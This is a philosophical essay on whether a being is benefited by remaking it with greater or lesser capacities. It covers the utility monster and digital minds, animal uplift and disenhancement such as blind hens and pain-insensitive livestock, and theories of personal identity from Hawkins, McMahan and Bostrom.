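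Giving priority to the worst off offers some protection against a being with an enormous capacity for welfare, but only if the worst off are those with the least welfare. Suppose that this being has 1,000 units of welfare out of a possible million, while a person has 60 out of a possible 100. The person has less welfare and so comes first, though a large enough gain for the other being could still outweigh this. Vallentyne instead measures welfare as a share of capacity. The person is then at 60% and the other being at 0.1%, so the other being comes first. Vallentyne's proposal avoids requiring people to give everything to mice, but it could require them to give everything to this being.

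A rising ceiling makes this worse. If the being's capacity doubles whenever its welfare doubles, it will stay at 0.1% of its capacity however much it receives, and its claim will never weaken. McMahan's standards allow this, because he measures an enhanced being against its enhanced capacities.

Lohmar's two comparisons would at least keep human interests from being ignored entirely. Lohmar imagines a being that can gain a million times as much as any person, and supposes that the same resources could instead give a billion people the most that a person can gain. Helping the people would produce a thousand times as much welfare, so they should come first. But Nozick's monster gains more than everyone else put together, and Lohmar leaves open whether it should then get everything. If the number of people needed to outweigh the monster grows with its ceiling, there will not be enough people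 once the ceiling is high enough.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humanity keeps 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be more than 90% as good for people as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer. They recognise that making the arrangement last is the harder task. The argument for taking the final 0.01% would still apply after the compromise was made, and it would get stronger if the digital minds became even better at using resources.

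They also mention the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that people have a reason not to create beings with such strong claims. Someone who planned to keep enlarging a single bee's mind would have to consider this, unless they could also use their unlimited means to provide everything the bee might come to need.

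## Raising or lowering an animal's capacities for its own good

According to the third premise of the remaking argument, greater capacities would allow a being more welfare. Uplift means raising an animal's mental capacities, usually towards or beyond the human level. Its supporters think the premise is true of apes, elephants and dolphins, and that people should act on it. Other writers want to take capacities away from hens, pigs and laboratory mice, also for the animals' own good. Both could be right, because whether a capacity makes an animal's life better or worse can depend on where the animal lives.

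### The case for uplift

In *All Together Now*, a paper from 2006, the futurist George Dvorsky (2021) argues that once people know how to uplift the cleverest animals, they will have a duty to do so. His main premise is that uplift would give these animals better lives, because if they could reason better and manage their surroundings, they would stand to gain everything that people value.

Dvorsky also appeals to fairness. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Dvorsky thinks they should not know their species either. Since they might turn out to be apes in a world run by humans, they would choose rules that gave apes access to enhancement. Dvorsky adds that people would be hypocritical to enhance themselves and leave other intelligent animals to fend for themselves.

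The appeals to fairness and hypocrisy both depend on the premise that uplift would give animals better lives. Rawls's choosers would insist on uplift only if an uplifted ape were better off than a well-treated ordinary one. People who took a drug would not be hypocrites for withholding it from dogs if it could not benefit the dogs.

Much of Dvorsky's evidence that uplift would give animals better lives comes from human history. In 2006, nearly 80 of the Nukak, a nomadic people in Colombia, left the forest and asked to join the settled population. One of them laughed at the idea that they might be sad to leave, and they listed pots, matches, soap and shoes among the things they liked. Dvorsky treats such contact as a precursor to uplifting animals. Many readers will find the comparison offensive, and it also doesn't support his claim. The Nukak gained new goods but no new capacities, because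 they already had the capacities to use and enjoy everything they asked for.

Dvorsky's other, more relevant example is a project by the Great Ape Trust in Iowa, which in 2005 moved eight bonobos into a house with 18 rooms, a kitchen, musical instruments and touch screens that showed more than 250 symbols. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that they would learn to communicate complex ideas, because bonobos do not seem to grasp syntax or think about the past and future. Dvorsky accepts that such projects can't go far without biological changes. The house may have brought the bonobos nearer to their welfare ceiling, but we can't tell from it how much they would gain from a higher one.

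Critics complain that uplift is human-centred. Futurismic's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011) objects to picturing minds on a ladder, with humans at the top and apes a little lower down, wishing they could climb. A well-fed dog chasing a stick, if it could speak, would probably say that everyone would prefer to be a dog. Dvorsky answers that the aim is to give animals better health and abilities, not to make them human, and that humans should go beyond their own limits too. He calls his view "intellicentric", or centred on intelligence.

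This reply deals with the charge of favouring humans, but Dvorsky still has to explain why more intelligence would improve an ape's life when a better sense of smell might not. Elsewhere he suggests thinking of great apes as disabled humans, but apes seem disabled only to someone who measures them by human abilities. He also concedes that an uplifted animal would in effect be a new person, though it would remember its past much as an adult remembers childhood. That concession matters more for the argument's fourth premise, about survival, than for its third.

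The philosophers Magaña and Paez give a different reason for uplift. They argue that, if the technology existed, people would have some obligation to give animals the capacities they need to take part in democratic politics. Animals that can't state their interests, organise, or hold their representatives to account are vulnerable to many serious harms. Protecting animals from these harms could justify uplift even if political activity didn't raise an animal's welfare ceiling. A benefactor with unlimited means could protect the animals directly, without uplift.

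### What counts as enhancing an animal

Whether uplift would enhance an animal depends partly on what "enhance" means. The bioethicists Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane, whose work is discussed in *Well-being and enhancement*, distinguish two meanings. A functional enhancement improves some capacity, such as vision or intelligence. On their "welfarist" definition, an enhancement is a biological or psychological state that makes a good life more likely in the relevant circumstances. They had people in mind, but both definitions can apply to animals. The remaking argument relies on the assumption that a benefactor can enhance a being in the welfarist sense by improving its capacities.

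*When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) points out that losing some of a capacity can make a person's life better. The same seems true of animals. A dog that panics at fireworks might be better off with duller hearing, at least if it lives in a city.

Neither definition settles who benefits from a change. A farmer who breeds hens to lay more eggs has improved one of their functions, but not for their sake. Samantha Noll warns that breeding for productivity has already produced severely unhealthy chickens, and that genetic engineering with the same aim could do more harm. Some changes help both the farmer and the animal. *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* lists resistance to disease, cattle that never grow horns, and boars whose meat lacks the unpleasant smell known as boar taint. Farmers would then have no reason to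 dehorn the cattle or castrate the boars, both of which are painful. A hornless cow lacks something that cattle use, but on a farm that removes horns she is better off never growing them.

Sarah Chan, in *Should we enhance animals?* (2009), argues that if people can have a moral obligation to enhance humans, they can have one to enhance animals. This is hard to deny if the reason to enhance humans is to make their lives better, since animals' lives can also go better or worse. But the obligation would then cover only changes that are good for the animal, and it remains to be shown that a more humanlike mind is one of them.

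### Whether an animal lacks anything by lacking human goods

In *Do Animals Have a Bad Life?*, Hauskeller (2018) rejects the belief that an animal's nature alone prevents its life from ever being as good as a human's. He thinks this belief is plausible only if there are objective goods that animals cannot have. Even if there are, he thinks it best to treat them as relative to species, so that each kind of animal has its own set. On this view, a dog that can't read novels isn't missing anything that is good for dogs, and people have no duty to raise its capacities on the ground that its life is bound to be worse than theirs.

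A hedonist could reject the first step of Hauskeller's argument. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only good, and dogs can feel it, but if a larger mind can feel more pleasure, a dog's welfare ceiling may still be lower than a person's. The argument works best against people who believe in a single list of goods for everyone.

It also seems to count against enhancing humans. Suppose a treatment let people sense magnetic fields and make a new kind of art out of them. If what is good for people depends on human nature, this art would benefit them no more than novels benefit a dog. Someone who finds human enhancement misguided can accept that result. Others might reply that human nature is unusually open-ended. People already value understanding, and human nature doesn't determine how much of it is enough, so a better memory would give them more of something that is already good for them.

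The things that are good for dogs can be open-ended too. Dogs enjoy company, play and interesting smells, and it is not obvious how much of these is enough. If a better memory can benefit a person by helping them understand more, a keener nose can benefit a dog by letting it smell more.

Longer life is another difficult case for Hauskeller's view. Most owners of a healthy twelve-year-old dog think that another twelve good years would benefit it, though very few dogs live that long. The view can explain this if a dog's nature determines only what kinds of things are good for it, because the extra years would contain more walks and company. But if a dog's nature also limits how much of these goods it can benefit from, a dog that has had a normal lifespan would gain nothing by living longer, which is hard to believe.

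The view is therefore more plausible as a claim about kinds of good than about amounts. On that version, the third premise fails for language and philosophy but holds for capacities that give an animal more of what is already good for it. A benefactor could greatly raise a dog's welfare ceiling while keeping the animal recognisably a dog.

### Tooley's kitten

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the philosopher Michael Tooley imagined injecting a kitten with a chemical that would give it a brain like a human's. The kitten would grow into a cat with all the mental abilities of an adult human, including thought and speech. Tooley used the example to attack the principle that a fetus already has a right to life because it will normally develop the properties that give adults this right.

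Tooley judges that a talking cat would have as strong a right to life as a person, but that it would not be seriously wrong to leave an ordinary kitten without the injection. He then relies on what he calls the moral symmetry principle. Suppose a process normally leads to some outcome, nothing else about it matters morally, and stopping it takes hardly any effort. Tooley holds that deliberately stopping the process before the outcome is then morally no different from deliberately not starting it, as long as the motive is the same. So if someone injected a kitten by accident, it would not be seriously wrong to neutralise the chemical before the kitten's mind had changed. The kitten's potential would not give it a right to life, and Tooley concludes that a fetus's potential does not give it one either.

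Tooley's conclusion is about rights, and he insists that a right to life does not depend on how valuable the life is. A kitten could benefit from the injection without having a claim to it, just as a stranger could be much better off with a free piano without having a claim to one. Most people's confidence that it is permissible not to inject kittens therefore doesn't show that kittens would gain nothing from the injection.

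Whether withholding the injection deprives the kitten depends on what "deprive" means. It takes away nothing that the kitten has, and the kitten can still have an excellent life for a cat. But if the kitten would survive the change and its later welfare would count as its own, it misses a benefit, perhaps an enormous one. On Hauskeller's view, it misses nothing, because conversation is not good for cats. Once the cat could talk, though, conversation presumably would be good for it, and silencing it would be a serious loss. The change itself makes a new misfortune possible, as it does for McMahan's Superchimp.

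### What laboratories have done to animals' minds

Biologists have been altering animals' learning and memory for decades, though nobody can yet do to a kitten what Tooley imagined. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group reported engineering mice to make more of a protein called NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice remembered objects for longer than ordinary mice and learned faster to find a hidden platform in a pool of water.

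Two years later, Min Zhuo's laboratory found that such mice also reacted more strongly to the lasting pain of inflammation, though their reactions to brief pain were normal. The same receptor helps the brain store memories and sustain pain. So a change that improved a capacity also seems to have made worse suffering possible.

Other experimenters have put human cells into animals' brains. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* describes mice that received human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons. These mice did better than ordinary mice in tests of learning and memory, including fear conditioning, in which a mouse learns that a cue such as a sound predicts an electric shock. A mouse that learns this sooner has a better memory in one sense, but it also becomes afraid sooner.

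In 2019 researchers in China reported that they had given rhesus monkeys extra copies of the human version of MCPH1, a gene involved in brain development. Five of the eleven monkeys survived to take part in the tests. Their brains matured more slowly than those of other monkeys, as human brains do, and they did better at a short-term memory task.

In 2022 a Stanford group implanted brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, into newborn rats. Some of the human neurons responded when the group moved the rats' whiskers. The group also trained rats to lick for water when light activated the human cells. The rats did not become noticeably cleverer, but *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* suggests that future organoid transplants may be more likely to enhance animals than transplants of other human cells. It recommends testing the animals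 for particular capacities that matter morally, for example by using mirrors to look for self-awareness.

In 2025, researchers reported on mice given smaller pieces of the human genome. At Duke University, mice with the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene's activity, grew brains about 6.5% larger than normal. At Rockefeller University, mice with the human form of a protein called NOVA1 made different calls. Neither result shows that the animals had more to communicate or enjoyed their lives more.

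Thomas Baldwin, who helped write a 2011 report on research on animals containing human material for Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, proposed a "Great Ape Test", under which researchers would hold off if modified monkeys began to acquire abilities like a chimpanzee's. *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?* doubts that a research animal will ever develop humanlike self-consciousness, which takes years to appear even in human infants and requires the right upbringing. It also treats as arrogant the assumption that human cells must improve an animal's brain.

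For a benefactor, the main limitation of these experiments is that they don't measure welfare ceilings. A mouse's time in a maze shows that a capacity has been raised, but finding out whether its ceiling has risen too would require a way to measure how good its best moments are, which is no easier in mice than in bees.

### Blind hens

Disenhancement means removing an animal's capacities so that it suffers less in the conditions people keep it in. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who used Aristotle's word "telos" for an animal's nature and the interests that come with it. Rollin thought that farmers should respect those interests, but also that "telos is not sacred," as *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) quotes him. He saw nothing wrong with changing animals' nature if the change would make them happier without harming anyone else.

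Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, proposed a principle of "conservation of welfare" to guide genetic engineering, roughly that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock. *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* adds that a harmful change could satisfy the principle if a second change made up for it. The principle does not require making an animal's life as good as possible, but it allows a benefactor to reduce an animal's capacities when that would help it.

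The philosopher Paul Thompson, who coined the term "disenhancement", made blind chickens its standard example. Hens in large flocks often peck out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat each other. Hens blinded by a natural mutation seemed to cause less trouble. If only the animals' welfare matters, it looks as if farmers should breed blind hens, but almost everyone finds the idea appalling. Thompson could not find a good argument for that reaction.

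The original evidence comes from an experiment in Ahmed Ali's *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens* (1983). Ali kept blind and sighted hens in flocks of two sizes, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of floor per bird. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs and each needed about 44 grams less feed a day. Crowding affected their performance less, they kept more of their feathers, and Ali found circumstantial evidence that they were under less stress.

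Later experiments make the blind hens' lives look much worse. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins et al., 2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks spent less time close to other birds and were less likely to do the same things at the same time. They also walked in circles, pecked at the air and stared upwards. In a follow-up that Sandøe and colleagues describe, almost 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died in the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks. Among adults, hens blind from hatching spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2% for sighted hens.

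Sandøe and colleagues suggest that Ali's blind hens did well by comparison because the sighted hens in that experiment were pecking each other so badly. The sighted hens in the later work did not have this problem. If this is right, the experiments do not conflict. Blindness deprives a hen of company and exploration and makes eating harder, but it may still be better than sight in a flock where severe pecking is common.

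The philosophical problem would remain if some other disenhancement clearly helped. The veterinary scientist John Webster thinks people should respect an animal's telos even when there is no evidence of suffering. On Rollin's understanding of telos, though, a blind strain has a new nature, and sight is not among its interests. Hauskeller's view faces the same difficulty, because if each kind of animal has its own goods, breeders might be able to create a new kind whose goods don't include sight.

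An opponent could insist on judging every hen by the nature of its ancestor, the jungle fowl. Sandøe and colleagues ask why that nature should matter if it makes no difference to any animal's experience. Sara Ortiz, in *Beyond Welfare*, answers that respect for an animal's dignity is a reason not to block its species' normal functions, even when blocking them would improve its welfare, though other reasons can outweigh this one. If Ortiz is right, disenhancing the hen might be wrong even if it is good for the hen.

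### Removing what makes pain bad

Another proposal would make an animal mind pain less without changing its senses. Pain has a sensory side, which includes its location and whether it burns or throbs, and an affective side, which is how much the animal minds it. These two sides depend on partly different brain regions. People who take morphine sometimes report that they can still feel a pain but that it no longer bothers them much.

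Adam Shriver has suggested replacing all factory-farmed animals with animals that lack certain enzymes involved in making lasting pain unpleasant. Zhuo's laboratory had already bred mice without two such enzymes, and the mice reacted normally to brief pain but much less to inflammation. In *No Pain, No Gain?*, Devolder and Eggel (2019) propose something similar for research animals, of which the European Union uses about 12 million a year.

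An animal that doesn't mind pain might injure itself. Devolder and Eggel reply that it should still guard itself against immediate harm if its reactions to brief pain are intact. They also mention that findings about two human genes, FAAH and FAAH-OUT, suggest it may be possible to reduce pain without reducing pleasure. Those findings come from the case of a Scottish woman who has felt almost no pain or anxiety. She is cheerful but has often burned herself without noticing.

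People might also treat disenhanced animals more carelessly. Devolder and Eggel accept that this would be a strong objection if the animals ended up worse off overall. Another worry is that disenhancement makes it easier to go on using animals. Devolder and Eggel reply that doctors give methadone to people addicted to heroin while still trying to prevent addiction. They admit that this worry is more serious for farms, because European law sets the eventual end of animal experiments as a goal but has no similar goal for factory farming.

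*Animal Morality* discusses a hypothetical animal engineered as an embryo to be incapable of distress. Because sympathy requires the ability to feel distress, the animal can't sympathise with others either. The paper argues that this harms the animal even if it never suffers. A hedonist will not agree that losing sympathy is bad in itself, but may still worry that the animal would also miss the pleasures of close company.

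If engineers could remove only the unpleasantness of pain, they would raise the lowest level of welfare an animal can reach without changing its welfare ceiling. But if good feelings depend on the same mechanisms as bad ones, the intervention would also lower the ceiling.

### Shrinking the beneficiary

Someone trying to maximise welfare may have a reason to reduce an animal's capacities. Suppose a blind hen fares better than a sighted one in a crowded shed. The figures below are invented.

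| Bird | Welfare in a crowded shed | Welfare in a good yard |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted hen | −4 | 8 |
| Blind hen | −1 | 5 |
| Bird that feels nothing | 0 | 0 |

If a farmer cannot change the shed, birds that feel nothing get the best score. United Poultry Concerns' *Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?* reports that Peter Singer, when asked about a "brainless bird" grown for meat, called it an ethical improvement on the present system. The zeros in the last row are only a convenience, since such a bird would have no welfare at all, like ThermoRex before it got its AI. Raising these birds would avoid suffering, but none of them would be doing well.

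A benefactor with unlimited means can provide a yard, where the sighted hen does best. Most arguments for disenhancement assume that the hen will stay in the shed, so they give such a benefactor no reason to reduce her capacities.

A benefactor who measures success by how close a hen is to its own maximum welfare may be tempted to lower that maximum. Suppose the hen has 6 units of welfare out of a possible 10. The benefactor could improve its life until it has 10, or reduce its capacities until 6 is the most it can have. Either way the hen reaches 100% of its capacity, but in the second case it feels no better than before. The same problem arises if the benefactor tries to minimize the number of frustrated wants, since removing a want lowers that number as much as satisfying it does. If reducing the hen's capacities is easier, a benefactor with either goal has no reason to improve its life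 instead.

Dvorsky condemns one way of lowering animals' capacities, which is to engineer them for dangerous or degrading work and leave them unable to understand what is wrong with it. He calls these imagined animals "happy slaves". If they are happy, his objection can't be about how they feel. He thinks it wrong to limit a sentient being so that it can't take a full part in society, which fits his belief that society's goods are good for apes as well as people. Someone who shares Hauskeller's view would need a different objection, such as that the animals' owners exploit them.

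Defenders of disenhancement also reply that breeding does not make any animal worse off. A vet who neuters a cat takes something away from it, but a hen from a blind strain never had sight to lose, and if the breeder had chosen differently, a different hen would have hatched. The philosopher Clare Palmer, who co-wrote *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, argues that before conception there is nobody whose rights the breeder could violate.

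The reply also means that breeding does not make any animal better off. The blind hen cannot have gained from its blindness if it would otherwise not have existed. At most, the breeder has replaced one possible hen with another whose life contains less suffering. Uplift through breeding has the same limitation. A programme that produced cleverer chimpanzees in each generation might create many excellent lives, but it would not benefit the chimpanzees alive when it began.

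Whether a change can harm or benefit an animal therefore depends partly on when it is made. Palmer points out that if a chemical in a hen's feed blinded the embryos she was already carrying, it could harm or benefit the chicks that hatched, even though they might be no different from chicks bred to be blind. Editing an existing embryo's genes could also harm or benefit the animal that develops from it, unless the edit replaces it with a different individual. Someone who wants to help a particular hen has to change that hen in a way she survives, rather than breed a better one.

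## Whether a remade being survives and gains

Remaking a bee benefits that bee only if it survives the change and its later welfare counts as its own gain. These are the last two premises of the remaking argument.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people really wish their friends the greatest goods, such as being gods. Gods are so far above people that the two can't be friends, so anyone who got this wish would lose the friend. Aristotle answers that to wish someone well for his own sake is to wish good to him as the sort of being he is. People can therefore wish a friend the greatest goods only while he remains human. Aristotle adds that they may not wish him all of those, since everyone wishes good to himself most of all.

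Later he remarks that nobody would choose to possess the whole world if it meant first becoming someone else. He adds that God already has the good, presumably meaning that good in another being's life is no use to oneself.

The remark about the whole world requires only that the beneficiary stay the same individual. The answer about friends also requires him to stay the same sort of being, so it rules out making him a god even if he would survive it. Someone who doesn't tie a being's good to its kind can accept the first condition and reject the second. But a remade bee might fail to meet even the first, because Aristotle identifies a person most of all with the part that thinks, and the bee's benefactor would have given it that part.

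### Sharon and Chloe

Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, asks why some radical changes are good for the people who undergo them and others bad. She counts a change as radical if it alters several of someone's core values or a deeper feature of their psychology, such as a personality trait. She thinks most very radical changes are bad for people, but describes one that seems good.

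Hawkins describes Sharon, a talented painter whose repeated episodes of major depression stop her working and damage her relationships. Sharon has come to see the illness as something she must endure to be creative, and is even somewhat proud of it. A drug would end the depressions, but it would also subtly alter her personality, and she would give up her artistic career. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships, and look back on taking the drug as an excellent choice. Sharon doesn't want this future and doesn't now think it would be good for her, but Hawkins expects most readers to think it would.

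The approach Hawkins calls the future-based reasons view explains why. On this view, the best choice for someone is the one leading to the future with the most welfare for them. How good that future is depends on what the person and the world will be like then, regardless of what the person wants now or would want if fully informed. The view is compatible with hedonism and objective-list theories, but it excludes desire theories. It also excludes the idea that a life can be better because of its overall shape, such as improving towards the end.

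The same view has a much stranger implication for Chloe. A scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration", which would erase her beliefs, memories and values and then adjust her personality, for example by giving her the degree of extroversion that most often leads to happiness. Her life is going fairly well, but her values and temperament sometimes get in the way of her goals. As she is, she "faces a lifetime welfare ceiling", which the alteration would let her pass. The future-based view implies that she should accept if her life afterwards would contain more welfare than any life open to her now. Hawkins shares the common intuition that this can't be the best choice for Chloe.

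The scientist's offer is the remaking argument applied to a person. Anyone who thinks Chloe should refuse but Sharon should take the drug needs to find a difference between them.

### Whether identity separates the two cases

Hawkins distinguishes two things someone might mean by saying that the woman who wakes up after the alteration won't be Chloe. They might mean that she won't be the same individual, which is a claim about numerical identity. Or they might mean that she won't have the traits, values and self-conception that make Chloe who she is, which Hawkins calls character identity.

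Whether Chloe survives in the numerical sense depends on what people fundamentally are. If they are human organisms, she survives because the organism does. If they are minds that depend on particular brains, she survives as long as her brain can still produce consciousness. The alteration ends her existence only if people are essentially persons, whose survival consists in overlapping psychological connections such as memories and intentions.

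Hawkins rejects this last view because of an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captor tells you that he will erase your mind, give you false memories that make you think you are someone else, and then torture you. Hawkins thinks it makes perfect sense to fear the torture as well as the erasure. If so, people can survive the loss of everything distinctive about their minds, and Chloe survives too. Williams did not go that far, and stressed that people's intuitions about such cases vary with the description.

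Character identity seems more relevant, since Chloe becomes a new self on almost any account of it. But Sharon might become one too. Some theories, inspired by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, define people by what they value on reflection, and a few years after starting the drug Sharon will care little about most of what matters to her now. Narrative theories hold that a self is the story someone tells about their own life. To benefit from the drug, Sharon may have to accept that she was never as deep as she thought, nor other people as shallow, and she may be unable to fit this into one coherent story. Neither kind of theory specifies how much change is too much, so a character-based objection to changing Chloe might also count against treating Sharon.

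Hawkins also doubts that staying the same is good for people in itself. Someone who values a project usually thinks it would be a mistake not to value it. This explains why people resist losing their values, but it does not show that losing them would make people worse off. Hawkins argues that simply declaring radical change bad for people, and worse the larger it is, gives the right answer about Chloe only "at the price of great mystery".

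### The cost of starting again

Hawkins finds a more promising explanation in how hard the transition can be. After a radical change, people may no longer enjoy their old work or get on with their old friends. It takes time to find new work and friends, and until they do, their welfare may be very low.

Suppose Chloe's present life gives her 6 units of welfare a year. After the alteration, she would have −2 units a year for five years while she built a new life, and then 8 units a year. If she has 50 years left, the alteration gives her (5 × −2) + (45 × 8) = 350 units, compared with 300 if she stays as she is. If she has only 20 years left, it gives her 110 units, compared with 120 if she stays as she is. This fits Hawkins's suggestion that starting again is more likely to be worthwhile for the young. It is also more likely to be worthwhile for people like Sharon, whose relationships and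 work are already suffering.

How much Chloe loses depends on the theory of welfare. If only pleasure matters, she can avoid most of the loss by looking for simple pleasures instead of new friends and a new career. Hawkins counts this against simple hedonism. If lasting relationships and absorbing projects are good in themselves, she loses much more, and the alteration would very rarely be best for someone with a decent life.

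This might reassure Chloe, but a benefactor with unlimited means could still support her through the bad years and add a thousand good ones afterwards. Some losses would remain, because nobody can replace a thirty-year friendship in less than thirty years, but enough later welfare could outweigh them. On the future-based view, Chloe should then accept. A bee has even less to rebuild. Hawkins admits that she hasn't entirely solved the problem, and suggests that identity matters when other goods depend on it: "Some of my prudential goods require that I be me." If Chloe is married, that gives her a reason to protect her marriage, but it doesn't show that her current goods are the best she could have.

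### The Cure

Jeff McMahan gives mental ties a larger role in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). In an example he calls the Cure, you are 20 and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, but you would remember nothing of your past, and your character and values would be radically different. Those sixty years alone would be better than your entire life without the treatment. McMahan thinks most people would at least doubt the wisdom of taking it.

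He accepts that you would survive. On his view, a mind continues as long as enough of the same brain still supports consciousness. But he thinks the reason to care about one's own future also depends on psychological unity, which has three parts: how much of a mental life carries over, how rich that mental life is, and how far its earlier and later states refer to each other, as when a memory refers back to an experience or an intention refers forward to an act.

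McMahan therefore multiplies the value of a future good by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of these ties, including the physical continuity of the brain. The result is the strength of someone's present interest in that good, which he calls a time-relative interest. Suppose each good year is worth 10 units. Five more good years as yourself, with ties of 1, give an interest of 5 × 10 × 1 = 50. Sixty good years after the Cure, with ties of 0.05, give 60 × 10 × 0.05 = 30, so you should refuse the Cure. If the ties after the Cure were 0.1, the second figure would be 60 and you should accept.

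On the future-based view, one should take the Cure, and no such calculation is needed. Hawkins suspects that McMahan is right about how most people would feel, but doubts that these feelings show what they have reason to do. That doubt is a problem for her own argument, which relies on another feeling, the fear of torture after the captor has erased one's mind. If I can dread that pain as mine, I should also be able to look forward to an equal pleasure as mine, but many people find this much harder.

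McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, accepts both reactions. He thinks that the bare continuity of consciousness is enough to make someone fear extreme suffering in the near future, but gives them little or no interest in benefits, especially distant ones. This makes remaking a worse gamble for a benefactor than it looks. Before the procedure, the being would have a strong interest in avoiding pain soon after a failure, but perhaps little interest in centuries of happiness after a success.

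McMahan applies his account to a dog that could become a person through genetic therapy. He finds it hard to deny that the change would be good for the dog, since its life as a whole would probably be much better. But the dog is so psychologically distant from the person it would become that, on his account, it has no serious interest in the change now. People might likewise have little reason to want to become like gods, with emotions they cannot yet imagine. Even if they survived the change, it would be "too much like becoming someone else".

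The hardest case for McMahan is a human fetus whose brain will never develop beyond the level of a dog's unless it has the same therapy. Most people think there is a strong reason to treat the fetus for its own sake and no such reason to treat the dog. Yet both have weak ties to the person they could become after the therapy, and both would have better lives after it. McMahan finds no difference between them that could justify the contrast, and he leaves the problem unsolved. Anyone who thinks the fetus has a great deal to gain will find it hard to deny that the dog does too.

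One response is to count the interests a being will have later. Dossena (2024), in *O dano da morte*, uses such future interests to answer three proposed counterexamples to McMahan's account. A remade dog would certainly have strong interests in its new life, but those interests would exist only if someone remade it. If nobody does, no such interest goes unmet. These interests are a reason to treat the dog well after the change, but it is much less clear that they are a reason to make the change.

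### Becoming posthuman

Bostrom is more optimistic about surviving a great enhancement. He concedes that an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, might agree that Joseph Haydn had the better life and still have no reason to become Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and might cease to exist even if the change were gradual. But someone could become posthuman without losing so much. For example, a treatment that stopped a person ageing would not by itself make them someone else.

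Changes to thought and emotion are less straightforward. Bostrom thinks a person is more likely to survive them with their life story intact if the changes are gradual, add capacities without removing old ones, and fit the story the person tells about their life. It also helps if the person freely and competently chooses each step, can still use their old capacities from time to time, and keeps their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. He doesn't think all of these are necessary, since people also survive migration, new careers and religious conversion.

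Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman with growing up. Adults think and feel very differently from the infants they once were. If a theory of identity is loose enough for the infant to survive this change, it should also allow people to survive becoming posthuman. If the theory is too strict for that, growing up also disrupts identity, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child. Bostrom adds that if people normally developed into posthumans, they would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

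The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that large changes of character are always bad. It is less effective against McMahan, who already holds that newborns have only weak interests in their adult lives. Children also help bring about their own growth by wanting to do what older children can do and practising until they can. As for misfortune, McMahan imagines discovering that dogs have always had the potential to become persons if stimulated intensively enough. He doesn't think people would conclude that all dogs had been unfortunate.

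Bostrom also considers commitments. Becoming posthuman might be bad overall for Mr Bloggs if he is devoted to his wife and she very much wants him not to do it. But most people's commitments are compatible with greater capacities, which would make some of them easier to keep.

He answers the objection about the clover and the fly by saying that a clover, unlike a person, has interests only in a metaphorical sense, while a person's interests can depend on what they care about. He also points out that some interests depend on staying as one is. People's need for sleep gives them a reason to sleep, but no reason to remain creatures that need it. Similarly, a bee's interest in nectar is a reason to feed it nectar, but not to keep it dependent on nectar. The reply gives less support to the idea that a bee has any interest in becoming something else, because nothing a bee cares about seems to require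 a larger mind.

### The body snatchers

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Nicholas Agar defends moderate improvements but argues that too much enhancement undermines human identity. He thinks people have both moral and self-interested reasons to reject clear cases of radical enhancement, even if no sharp line separates the moderate from the radical.

His central idea is transformative change. A review of *Truly Human Enhancement* explains it with his example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep all their memories but now have the aliens' values, and identify with them completely. Keeping their memories is not enough to make such a change attractive. It is also little comfort that the victims might later say they were glad of it, because they would be judging it by values the takeover gave them.

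Sharon's drug would also change the values she later uses to judge her choice. Her case may differ from the film's because she can already see some of what she would gain. She knows that depression is painful and has damaged her relationships, while the people in the film have no comparable reason to welcome the aliens.

McMahan gives another reason not to rely on later approval. Suppose a woman's daughter is born with spina bifida, a spinal defect, because of risks the woman took during pregnancy. Without the condition, the daughter might have had a better life, but with a different career, partner and children. As an adult, she may reasonably prefer the life she has because it contains the people and projects she loves. McMahan still thinks her mother acted wrongly. If people can come to approve of almost any decent life in this way, a remade being's gratitude would show that its life was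 worth living, but not that remaking it had been in its interests.

### A bee with nothing to betray

Most of these objections to changing someone's character hardly apply to a bee. It has no ideals for aliens to replace, no life story for a drug to interrupt and no promises to break. It could presumably keep what it has learned about flowers and become able to learn much more. On the future-based view, if the bee survives, its later welfare counts in full. So a bee might be a better candidate for remaking than Chloe.

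This reasoning assumes that the bee and the remade animal are the same individual. That might be true if the bee is an organism, or a mind that depends on a particular brain, although a brain of human size would need a different body. But if persons are essentially persons, meaning that they cannot exist without being persons, then nothing that began as a bee could become one, and the new person would be a separate individual who had replaced the bee. The theory also implies that none of us was ever a fetus. Hawkins thinks it plausible that she was once a fetus, and most people would agree.

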